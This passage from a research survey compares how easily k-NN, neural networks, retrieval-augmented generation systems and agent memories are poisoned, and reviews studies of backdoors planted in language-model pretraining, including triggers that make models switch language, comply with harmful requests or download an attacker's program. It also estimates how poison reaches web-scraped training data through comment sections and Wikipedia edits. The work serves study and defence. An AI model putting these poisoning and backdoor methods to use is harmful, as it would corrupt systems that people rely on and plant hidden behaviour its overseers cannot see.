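The errors on cats and dogs are easy to explain, because nearly every attack on those classes succeeded, which left little difference to predict. The errors on horses are harder to explain, because the success rates differed by 18 points and both predictors got the direction wrong. Getting eight of ten classes right is also modest evidence, since coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in 18.

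Other comparisons were more favourable. Among images with similar EPA, sorting by δ or τ separated easy attacks from hard ones better than sorting by EPA. Xu and colleagues compared pairs of wrong labels for the same image and found that larger differences in success generally went with larger average differences in δ. This pattern in averages doesn't mean that δ can reliably rank two labels for one image.

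The values of τ are also too low to rule out any typical attack, since the highest class average was 0.336% and the attacker's budget was 1%. They can help to rank targets, but even a higher value would not show that an attack must fail, because τ, like the lower bounds of Suya and colleagues, applies to one particular model.

The study's weakest results concern the scores from clean training. Xu and colleagues added a score that measures how often an image receives its most common label, so a defender can use it without knowing the true label. The most common label was the true one for about 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and for more than 99% of the fifth with the highest scores. Both EPA and the new score were much less predictive on TinyImageNet, although an earlier test on eight images there had seemed to confirm EPA. Xu and colleagues suspect that predictions during clean training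 are less stable when there are more classes and the features are less distinct. Whether δ and τ would do better on TinyImageNet is an open question.

### An experiment that could decide it

For neural networks, the evidence so far does not show whether closeness to the target model predicts which predictions change. Lu and colleagues aimed for target models but compared overall accuracy, while Xu and colleagues recorded individual predictions but measured the distance to a stand-in that the attack did not aim for. An experiment could settle this by measuring closeness to the intended target and individual predictions in the same poisoned networks.

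For each of several hundred images, the researchers could build several target models that all give the image the attacker's label but lie at different distances from the clean model. They would then poison the training data at a range of budgets, aim for each target in turn, and train on the result from several random starts. For every trained network, they would record whether the chosen image got the attacker's label and which other test predictions changed. They would also measure how close the network came to its target in three ways:

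- parameter distance, after reordering the hidden units to match the target's as closely as possible
- function distance on ordinary images
- the difference in loss on the chosen image itself

Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred images are enough to estimate function distance to within a few percent, so measuring it would take little computation. Finding which predictions changed would require the whole test set. If two networks disagree on 0.8% of images, a sample of 300 would contain only two or three of the disagreements.

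Two controls would separate changes in a model's parameters from changes in its predictions. The first reorders a network's hidden units, which changes the parameters but no predictions. The second moves the clean model's parameters by a fixed distance, in either a random or a harmful direction, so that the damage varies while the distance stays the same.

Researchers could test each measure by how well it predicts success on images and targets they had not used to fit the prediction. Suppose that, among networks with the same function distance and the same EPA for the chosen image, those closer to their targets in parameters gave the attacker's label more often. That would support the model-distance objective for neural networks. If parameter distance did not improve the prediction once the other measures were included, it would be better to treat a target model as a way of finding poison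 and to score the attack by the predictions it changes. Only function distance and changed predictions would also apply to k-NN, so a comparison between neural networks and k-NN would have to use those.

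## Whether instance-based learners are easier to poison

Researchers can count changed predictions for both neural networks and k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), so they can at least ask which is easier to poison. One view is that k-NN must be easier, because its prediction depends only on the few stored examples closest to the input. An attacker who knows the input can plant an example beside it, and with k = 1 that example determines the predicted label, however much clean data the learner has. A linear classifier is fitted to all its data at once, so one ordinary-looking example barely changes it.

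The opposing view is that instance-based learners are harder to poison, because each stored example has at most one vote in a prediction and an attacker can't give it more by making it extreme. In the six-point example, a stray point labeled A at 100 ruined the nearest-centroid classifier but changed 1-NN's predictions only far from the clean data. A defender can also count the votes behind a k-NN prediction and prove how many training examples could change without changing the prediction.

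Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends mostly on k.

### A certificate from the neighbours' votes

Jia and colleagues used the vote count to certify how many changes to the training set a prediction can withstand. To flip a prediction, an attacker must change at least half as many examples as the winning label's lead in votes, rounded up, so any smaller number of changes is certain to leave the prediction the same. Suppose k is 5,000, the value they used, and an image gets 3,100 votes for "7" and 700 for "1". After 1,199 changes, "7" still leads by at least 1,901 to 1,899. One more change could produce a tie, so the certificate is 1,199, or about 2% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

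The same gap gives a smaller certificate in partition voting, 599, because altering one example can change two votes. In bagging, one example can also affect several voters because it can appear in several random samples.

Jia and colleagues adjusted these defences to have similar accuracy on clean data, then compared their certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a method provably still gets right after poisoning. Nearest-neighbour methods did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. One variant, radius nearest neighbours, lets every training example within a fixed distance of the test input vote. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than partition voting's.

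Partition voting's certified accuracy at 1,000 alterations had to be zero in that test. To match the other methods' clean accuracy, it used 2,500 networks, each trained on about 24 digits, and even a unanimous vote of 2,500 can certify only 624 alterations. At 1,000, certified accuracy was about 41% for the radius method and about 18% for bagging. Still, the result reflects an advantage of nearest neighbours. Their voters are single examples that need no training, so a defender can add voters without leaving each one less data to learn from.

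The radius method also benefited from a proof that covers several test inputs at once. Suppose two test inputs have different predicted labels, and each label leads by five votes. An attacker who alters three training examples can flip either prediction, but not both. At best, the attacker adds three votes for each rival label and must still remove two supporting votes from each prediction. A training example has only one label, so it can't support both predictions, and the attacker would have to remove four examples but can alter only three. Grouping test inputs in this way added 15.1 points, about two-thirds of the lead over bagging. The argument doesn't work for k-NN, where every new neighbour also pushes an old one out of the vote.

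All this protection comes from a very large k. The 5,000 neighbours used on CIFAR-10 equal the number of images in an average class. Jia and colleagues found that a smaller k is more accurate on clean data but less robust, so someone who tunes k for accuracy may end up with a much weaker guarantee.

Li and colleagues tested k-NN as people normally use it, with k chosen by cross-validation, and accounted for the possibility that poisoned examples change which k is chosen. They asked whether removing up to n suspect examples from the training set could change a prediction. Their tool tries either to prove that no such removal would change the prediction or to find one that does.

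| Dataset | Suspect examples | Predictions proved stable | Predictions shown to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 180 (0.3%) | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 (0.3%) | 36.0% | 64.0% |
| Letter | 190 (1%) | 5.6% | 94.4% |

Letter, a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, has only about 730 training examples per class, so removing 190 examples can delete a quarter of a class. On the same tests, the certificate of Jia and colleagues covered 10% of the CIFAR-10 predictions and none of the Letter predictions. A k-NN classifier can therefore be very hard or very easy to poison, depending on its data and its k.

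### One attack on four kinds of learner

Gao and colleagues used the same attack on k-NN and four parametric learners: logistic regression, a two-layer fully connected network, a small convolutional network, and AlexNet, a deeper convolutional network. For each MNIST test image, they added copies of the image to the training set, labelled with the class the learner ranked second.

The neural networks were among the most accurate learners on clean data but were less robust under attack. k-NN with a large k was less accurate on clean data but kept a high accuracy under attack compared with the other learners. Gao and colleagues suggest that accurate models tend to fit their training data closely, so they also fit the mislabelled copies. They tried two standard remedies for overfitting on a fully connected network: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and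 a penalty on large weights. Both remedies improved accuracy on clean data but reduced it under attack.

These results come from one dataset and a handful of models, so they can't establish that accuracy causes vulnerability. But k-NN shows the same trade-off within a single learner. As k increased, its clean accuracy fell slightly, while the number of additions or replacements needed to flip a prediction rose almost in proportion to k. With a large k, it kept about 80% accuracy against 100 replacements per test image. Since 100 replacements can erase a lead of 200 votes, k must have been more than 200.

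Removing examples was a much less effective attack on k-NN. When an attacker deletes a neighbour, the next closest example takes its place, and it often has the same label.

The attack in this comparison is not equally strong against both kinds of learner. Copies of the target are about the best examples an attacker can add against k-NN, because no other example can be closer. Against a neural network, copying is only a heuristic, and a better attack might need fewer examples. The experiment may therefore overstate the networks' robustness, and correcting for this would only strengthen the case for k-NN with a large k. The experiment also involves no label checking. A person would notice a 7 labelled as a 1, and the ranking might be different for attacks that have to pass such a check.

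### Neighbours in learned features

Many systems that search for neighbours first use a neural network to turn each input into a list of features, then compare those features instead of the raw inputs. Such a system uses a parametric model to measure similarity but is still instance-based in how it answers.

Good features can make the neighbours' vote harder to poison. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues used hand-designed features that describe the edges in an image. When they switched to CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could poison 500 examples rose by 43.0 points. This is probably because CLIP places images of the same class closer together, so the neighbours agree more often.

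The certificate covers only the stored examples, though. In the six-point example with k = 3, an input at 1.2 has the As at 0, 1 and 2 as its neighbours, and their unanimous vote survives any one change to the stored data. If an attacker poisons the network that computes the features so that it maps this input to 9 but leaves the six points where they were, the neighbours become the Bs at 8, 9 and 10, although the attacker has not changed any stored example. For this reason, Jia and colleagues left pre-trained networks out of their main comparison, and assumed that CLIP was clean when they used it.

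An attacker can also exploit a clean feature network through feature collision, the method of Shafahi and colleagues. A dog photograph altered this way and stored with its correct label could become the nearest neighbour of a particular fish photograph and still pass a human check.

### Language models that look up documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is now a common mixed system. A retriever converts a question and every text in a store into lists of features called embeddings, finds the k texts most similar to the question, and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The store corresponds to k-NN's training set. Operators can add texts to it without retraining anything, and an attacker can do the same by editing a wiki page or uploading a file to a shared folder.

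*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The retriever must rank it among the top k texts for the question, and the language model must then give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no false answer, while a persuasive text on another subject will not be retrieved. In k-NN, the attacker only has to place an example close enough to the target input to be among its k nearest neighbours, because every neighbour's vote counts automatically.

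Zou and colleagues scored the attack by its success rate, the share of chosen questions that get the attacker's answer. The other two kinds of score would capture little of the attack's effect. Planting a document doesn't change the language model's parameters, so their distance from those of any target model stays the same. Overall accuracy may not change much either, because the retriever doesn't return the document for unrelated questions.

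The attack succeeded on 97% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, with five texts planted per question in a store of 2,681,468. The attacker could not read the store and had no access to the retriever or the language model. The system retrieved only five texts per question, so the planted texts could be the only ones the model received. Their share of the store, fewer than two per million, is therefore a poor measure of how hard the attack was. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such tests don't show whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence.

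*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question. Korn used a version of this attack on four systems that share the same store of 2.68 million passages and the same language model, GPT-5-mini:

- The standard design retrieves ten passages and answers in one step.
- The agentic design lets the model decide what to search for and when to stop.
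- The debate design gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model, and the copies discuss their answers.
- The recursive design collects about 2,600 passages on the topic, and the model writes code to search and compare them.

Korn planted either a plain passage that stated a false answer or a crafted one that also dismissed sources with the true answer as outdated. The retriever returned the crafted passage almost every time. It returned the plain one for about 61.5% of questions, or 94.5% in the recursive design. The success rates in the table cover only questions the system answered correctly without poison.

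| Design | Clean accuracy | Success, plain passage | Success, plain passage when retrieved | Success, crafted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 44.7% | 45.5% |

In every design except debate, the crafted passage gains more of its advantage from its wording than from better retrieval. In the standard design, retrieval raises the success rate from about 31% to 49%, and the wording raises it further to 82%.

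In a k-NN vote, one neighbour in ten could not outvote nine that agreed. A language model reads the passages together, so one passage can affect how much weight the model gives to the others. The comparison slightly overstates the language model's relative vulnerability, because Korn required only one of the ten clean passages to contain the right answer, so many questions may have had no clear majority for the right answer.

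The recursive design did best, but it also received about 260 times as many passages as the standard one, so Korn could not separate the effect of more evidence from the effect of a better way of reading it. The debate results are even harder to interpret, because the reimplemented system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without poison.

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried 225 combinations of document collection, retriever, query and targeted information, and found that retrieval for medical questions was vulnerable to poisoning.

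### Guarantees for retrieved text

If RAG is vulnerable because the model reads all the passages together, an obvious defence is to separate them and return to voting. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so one malicious passage can corrupt only one answer. Free-text answers are hard to count, so one version counts keywords, each at most once per answer, and asks the model to write a final answer from the frequent ones. If seven of ten answers contain "Everest", one malicious passage can reduce that count to six and add one to the count for "Fuji".

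Most of their tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. On the RealtimeQA question set, the defence reached 71% accuracy on clean data and certified 38% of answers as correct whatever the malicious passages contained. Ordinary RAG had 69% accuracy and no certified answers. As with k-NN, the guarantee depends on how many malicious texts reach the vote, and a larger store does not by itself strengthen it. The guarantee also requires more useful clean passages than malicious ones. An attacker who can plant five texts per question, like the one Zou and colleagues studied, could often break that condition.

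Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that counting keywords loses too much information, especially in long answers. Their defence keeps documents whole. The model answers from each document separately, a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. Finding this set is the maximum independent set problem, which Vartanian and colleagues used to prove that the best attack on k-NN is hard to find. With 20 documents or fewer, a computer can try every combination. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers higher-ranked documents, on the grounds that attackers find it harder to reach the top of search results.

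If the contradiction checker never made mistakes, this method would keep exactly the clean documents whenever they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues also proved that, with an imperfect checker, the probability of keeping any malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the checker's error rates are low enough.

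The theorem requires an accurate checker. With 20 documents, four of them malicious, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between clean answers less than about 3% of the time, and miss less than about 16% of contradictions between clean and malicious answers. The checker Shen and colleagues chose scores about 91% on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those benchmarks measure a slightly different task, but the scores give no reason to think the checker meets the 3% limit. The limit also gets stricter as the number of documents grows, yet the proof only applies when that number is large. Shen and colleagues' experiments indicate that the defence may still work well in practice, but the theorem is a weak reason to rely on it.

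Other defences give different kinds of guarantee. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) acts during retrieval and gives a sufficient condition for robustness. *PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined text, but a small shift might still change a name or a date in the answer.

### Agents that remember

Some language-model agents, which use tools such as email and calendars to carry out tasks, keep a memory between sessions. An attacker who can't write to this memory directly can put text in an email or web page that the agent will read. This attack must meet the two conditions for documents and a third, that the agent saves the text to memory so a later session can retrieve it.

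*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,240 test cases on two agent systems with the same language model. OpenClaw saved the poison in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once saved, the poison influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

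HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and copies its memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session. The poison therefore doesn't have to be similar to the new task to reach the model, which almost removes the retrieval condition. OpenClaw, by contrast, searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

The best of four existing filters for hidden instructions detected 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation, but only 42.5% of those disguised as ordinary facts or records of past work. Dash and colleagues note that in some of their tests the agent received the poisoned content directly instead of fetching it with a tool, so the rates in real use may differ.

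Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured each condition separately. They added one poisoned text to something the agent read in its first task, then followed the agent through later tasks with five different memory systems. These are the results for one language model, before they tailored the poison to each memory system:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Success when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
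|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

The share of tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the success rate after retrieval. That success rate is almost the same for four of the systems, so nearly all the difference between them comes from retrieval. Graphiti stores the poison as often as A-MEM does, but it returns short facts about how things are related, which can omit the malicious instruction.

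Tailoring the poison changed this pattern. On Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but success after retrieval rose from 24% to 64%, and the poison affected 46% of later tasks. A system that looks safe against a simple attack may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who has studied it.

Clean memories help protect an agent from poisoning, much as dense clean data around a target helps protect k-NN. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the agent started its tasks, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the poison affected none of its later tasks. On Memora, the poison affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task.

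Agent memory also differs from a k-NN training set, where poison stays as the attacker left it. An agent that retrieves poison may write it into new memories, which later tasks can then retrieve. With tailored poison on A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these later entries. A certificate against one malicious passage in ten would therefore not necessarily hold against an attacker who planted just one, because the agent can produce more.

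### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments shows whether instance-based learners in general are easier to poison. Jia and colleagues considered alterations, Gao and colleagues mainly compared learners under additions, and Li and colleagues considered removals. Gao and colleagues found removals to be a much harder way to attack k-NN, so a comparison would have to hold constant both the kind of change and the number of changes. For retrieval systems, it should also report how many planted texts reach the model, because five planted texts among 2.68 million can be all that the model reads.

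The learners should use the same features, so that any difference in vulnerability comes from how each one uses the examples and not from the quality of the features. A simple test would compare k-NN with a linear classifier, both using the output of one clean, fixed feature network. Researchers should vary k for k-NN and the penalty on large weights for the linear classifier, and compare the two at equal clean accuracy. Results from a single k would mostly reflect how cautiously that k was chosen.

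It is hard to compare k-NN with parametric learners under equally strong attacks. For k-NN with a fixed k, researchers can compute the exact number of training points an attack must replace, but for most parametric learners they can only find lower and upper bounds. Suppose changing the prediction for some input takes exactly 40 replacements for k-NN, while a linear classifier has a certificate proving that 10 are not enough and a known attack that uses 200. The linear classifier could be easier or harder to poison than k-NN, and only a better attack or a stronger proof could show which. If the best known attack on it needed only 30 replacements, k-NN would be more robust for that input.

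For language models, a comparison between retrieving documents and training on them is still missing. Korn kept the language model the same, but all four designs retrieve from the store. Researchers could plant false texts in a collection of documents, then either let a model retrieve from that collection or train the same model further on it. They would ask both versions the same target questions, along with unrelated ones to measure side effects. The number of planted texts should range from one per question to many, because a single retrieved text can change an answer, while training may require many repetitions of a claim to do so.

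## How much poison an attack needs, and whether attackers can place it

A few planted texts can change a retrieval system's answer no matter how many texts it stores. For trained models, researchers disagree about whether the danger depends on the poison's share of the training data or on the number of poisoned examples. As training sets grow, attacks get harder if the share matters, but probably get easier if the number matters, because larger sets draw on more sources that an attacker might reach.

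Simple learners offer support for both views. Moving class B's mean from 9 to 5 in the nearest-centroid classifier took three added examples when inputs had to lie between 0 and 10. In general, if m Bs at 0, the lowest permitted value, join n clean Bs with a mean of 9, the new mean is

9n / (n + m)

which equals 5 when m = 0.8n. Three million clean Bs therefore require 2.4 million poisoned ones. The reachability threshold for logistic regression is also a ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

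By contrast, k/2 copies (rounded up) are enough to flip one known k-NN prediction, however large the training set is. More data only shrinks the region where the copies must land, which matters only to an attacker who can't put them exactly on the target. For example, suppose k = 1 and class A's examples are evenly spaced between 0 and 2. With three examples, an input between them is on average 0.25 from the nearest, so the region is on average 0.5 wide. With 2,001 examples, the average width is 0.0005. If the defender raises k in proportion to the data, k/2 becomes a fixed share of the training set rather than a fixed number. The theorems of Gao and colleagues on voting learners likewise depend on whether the attacker's budget grows as fast as the data.

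A language model is parametric, like the nearest-centroid classifier. But an attacker who plants a backdoor in a language model only needs to control its output on inputs that contain the trigger, so the goal is closer to that of the attack on k-NN.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test which view holds for backdoors. They poisoned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the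 data and repeated every combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times.

The attack aimed to make models produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues scored the attack by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity is high for text that is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough at any size.

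For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. For the smallest model, trained on the standard amount of data, they made up 0.0035%, which is about 22 times as large a share. But the attack worked about equally well on both models.

Model size and training data grew together in most of these runs, so the results don't prove that clean data fail to dilute the poison. Larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. The runs with half and double the data help separate the effects of model size and data, but they cover only a fourfold range.

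In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a single open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate whether training resumed after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean data.

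### What changes the number

The number of poisoned examples needed is constant across dataset sizes only for a given attack and training procedure. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset), the language-switching attack passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when they lowered the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters) by a factor of 16.

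They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The curve they fitted to the results gives an estimate of about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success when fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and about 34 when fine-tuning on 100,000. They caution that other formulas might fit as well, but extra clean data evidently has little effect over this range.

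Adding clean data can still defeat an attack that has barely enough poison. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the poison was meant to make a model answer Michael in German without affecting its answers to control prompts. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, more clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples, or an average of 0.48 poisoned examples per batch.

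Another study reported its results by share, but they fit the number better. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models of five sizes on web text mixed with short texts that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave the favoured brand a higher probability. Since the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, we can work out roughly how many poisoned tokens each one saw:

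| Parameters | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |

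Among models with the same 0.001% share of poison, the shift ranges from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens mostly shifted by similar amounts, even when the shares differed tenfold. The shifts match least well between the models with 1.3 billion and 150 million parameters. Model size also varies, as in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, so larger size may again be offsetting the dilution of the poison.

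### General damage and the share

For damage to a model's general quality, the share of poisoned points is the more natural measure. Suppose poisoned Bs at 0 make up a share ε of class B in the nearest-centroid classifier. The mean moves from 9 to 9(1 − ε), a shift of 9ε, and the average squared distance from the clean Bs to the mean rises by 81ε². Doubling the share quadruples the damage, whatever the size of the dataset.

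Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, proved that damage generally grows with the square of a small share whenever the loss is smooth and training has reached a well-defined minimum. They then pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing gibberish or unexpected French, and found a different pattern. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly

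C · ε^a

where the exponent a was usually not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training, and both were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training run. A higher C means more damage at a given exponent, while a higher exponent means that damage fades faster as poison becomes rarer. It follows that a larger model could be more sensitive than a smaller one at high shares and less sensitive at low ones.

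Halder and colleagues built an exactly solvable regression problem to explain exponents other than 2. It has P weights to learn from D examples, and each example affects only one weight. The learner caps extreme values, which are rare but informative, at a level τ. A higher cap preserves more information but lets each poisoned example shift the learned weight further.

If D is not much larger than P, each weight has only a few clean examples, and one poisoned example can dominate it. The squared error on such a weight is about τ², and the fraction of weights affected is proportional to ε, so the poison adds damage of about ετ². If every weight has ample data, the poison shifts each weight by only about ετ, and the damage is about (ετ)².

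With the best choice of cap, damage scales with the share of poison raised to the power q/(q + 2) when data are scarce and 2 − 2/q when they are ample. A higher q means that extreme values are rarer. For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the share of poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth when data are scarce and to a hundredth when they are ample.

Halder and colleagues describe the link from this problem to language models as a hypothesis. Their results also don't conflict with the 250-document finding, because they measured performance on clean text, not the response to a trigger, and the two can be very different. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in models that they then trained to run commands on a computer. After pretraining, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared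 with 58.3% for a clean model.

### Whether a trigger acts like an empty region

The weights with few clean examples suggest a possible reason why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. In k-NN with k = 1, a poisoned example decides the prediction if no clean example is closer. A made-up trigger appears in almost no clean text, so the region around it may stay empty even as clean data is added. This is an interpretation that Souly and colleagues do not argue for, and Halder and colleagues' result concerns regression weights.

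Some of the evidence fits this. Clean training before the poisoning made little difference to how much poison an attack on Pythia needed. The fine-tuned Llama models mostly did not respond to strings that resembled the trigger, so if there is such a region, it is small.

Other results fit the comparison with k-NN less well. Clean data without the trigger can weaken a backdoor in a neural network, whereas distant examples have no effect on a k-NN prediction when k is fixed. Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Gemma-3-4b-it needed about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour when there were no clean ones, but in one run it answered in German 92% of the time after training on 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones. Perhaps the clean examples help the model learn when not to show the behaviour. A neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs,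 so regions with little or no clean data are never fully separate from the rest.

### What survives later training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences or on tasks with checkable results. A backdoor planted during pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives this later training.

In the Pythia experiments, more pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Each version started with nearly perfect success, but the speed of the decline depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison. They also simulated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. Training on 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought its success close to zero in Pythia. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour, but a real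 developer may not know which behaviour to oppose. Souly and colleagues left realistic safety training for later work.

Hu and colleagues tested a fuller version of the process by pretraining models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then training each model on clean data in three further stages. The backdoor made the model download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and the other was a rare string of characters placed in material the model read. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all three stages.

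| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three model sizes were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned data, so the larger models did learn more from the same poison, as the compensation argument requires. Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because a score of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. That rate may still be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up often.

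The experiment also shows that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string from about 500,000 to 2,500, using one training run at each level. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, even though 2,500 is ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed. Because the total amount of data stayed the same, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the result can't show which one mattered.

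Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. Clean fine-tuning reduced the shift caused by 0.1% poison from 18.6 to 7.4 points in their smallest model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in their largest. However, they planted a mild preference, while Hu and colleagues planted a fixed response to a trigger, and the two studies used different fine-tuning data. It is unclear which trend would hold for the much larger models that companies release.

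### Getting poison into the training data

Souly and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get it onto pages that a developer will collect, and then past the developer's filters.

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that placing poison in training data was practical. As Graf and colleagues describe it, some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses instead of files, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change what people download from them. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the same work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which they equate to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

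The second figure looks too high. It implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma, but Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. If Wikipedia's share of tokens is similar, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.004% of the dataset. That is still more than 20 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

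Graf and colleagues studied a route that reaches far more of the web, which is to post comments on other people's pages. They estimated the chance of success at each step:

- 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters used for Dolma 3.

Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance that trying to comment on a random page puts a poisoned document in the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which automated tools could easily do.

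This estimate is probably optimistic for the attacker. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments to avoid harming real websites, so they did not test spam filters or moderators. Their comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments may not have the same effect. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Placing poison in advertisements did not work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

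Some website owners may willingly poison training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign launched in January 2026 that asks site owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages. A member told the technology news site *The Register* that the data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the people behind the campaign work for major US AI companies. The campaigners say they want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity.

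Poison Fountain aims to damage models overall, so the success of 250 documents with a trigger is weak evidence of whether the project will work. It would probably need to poison a substantial share of the code that a model trains on. Landymore reports no measurement of its effect, and notes that it is uncertain how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the data.

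### What attackers do not know

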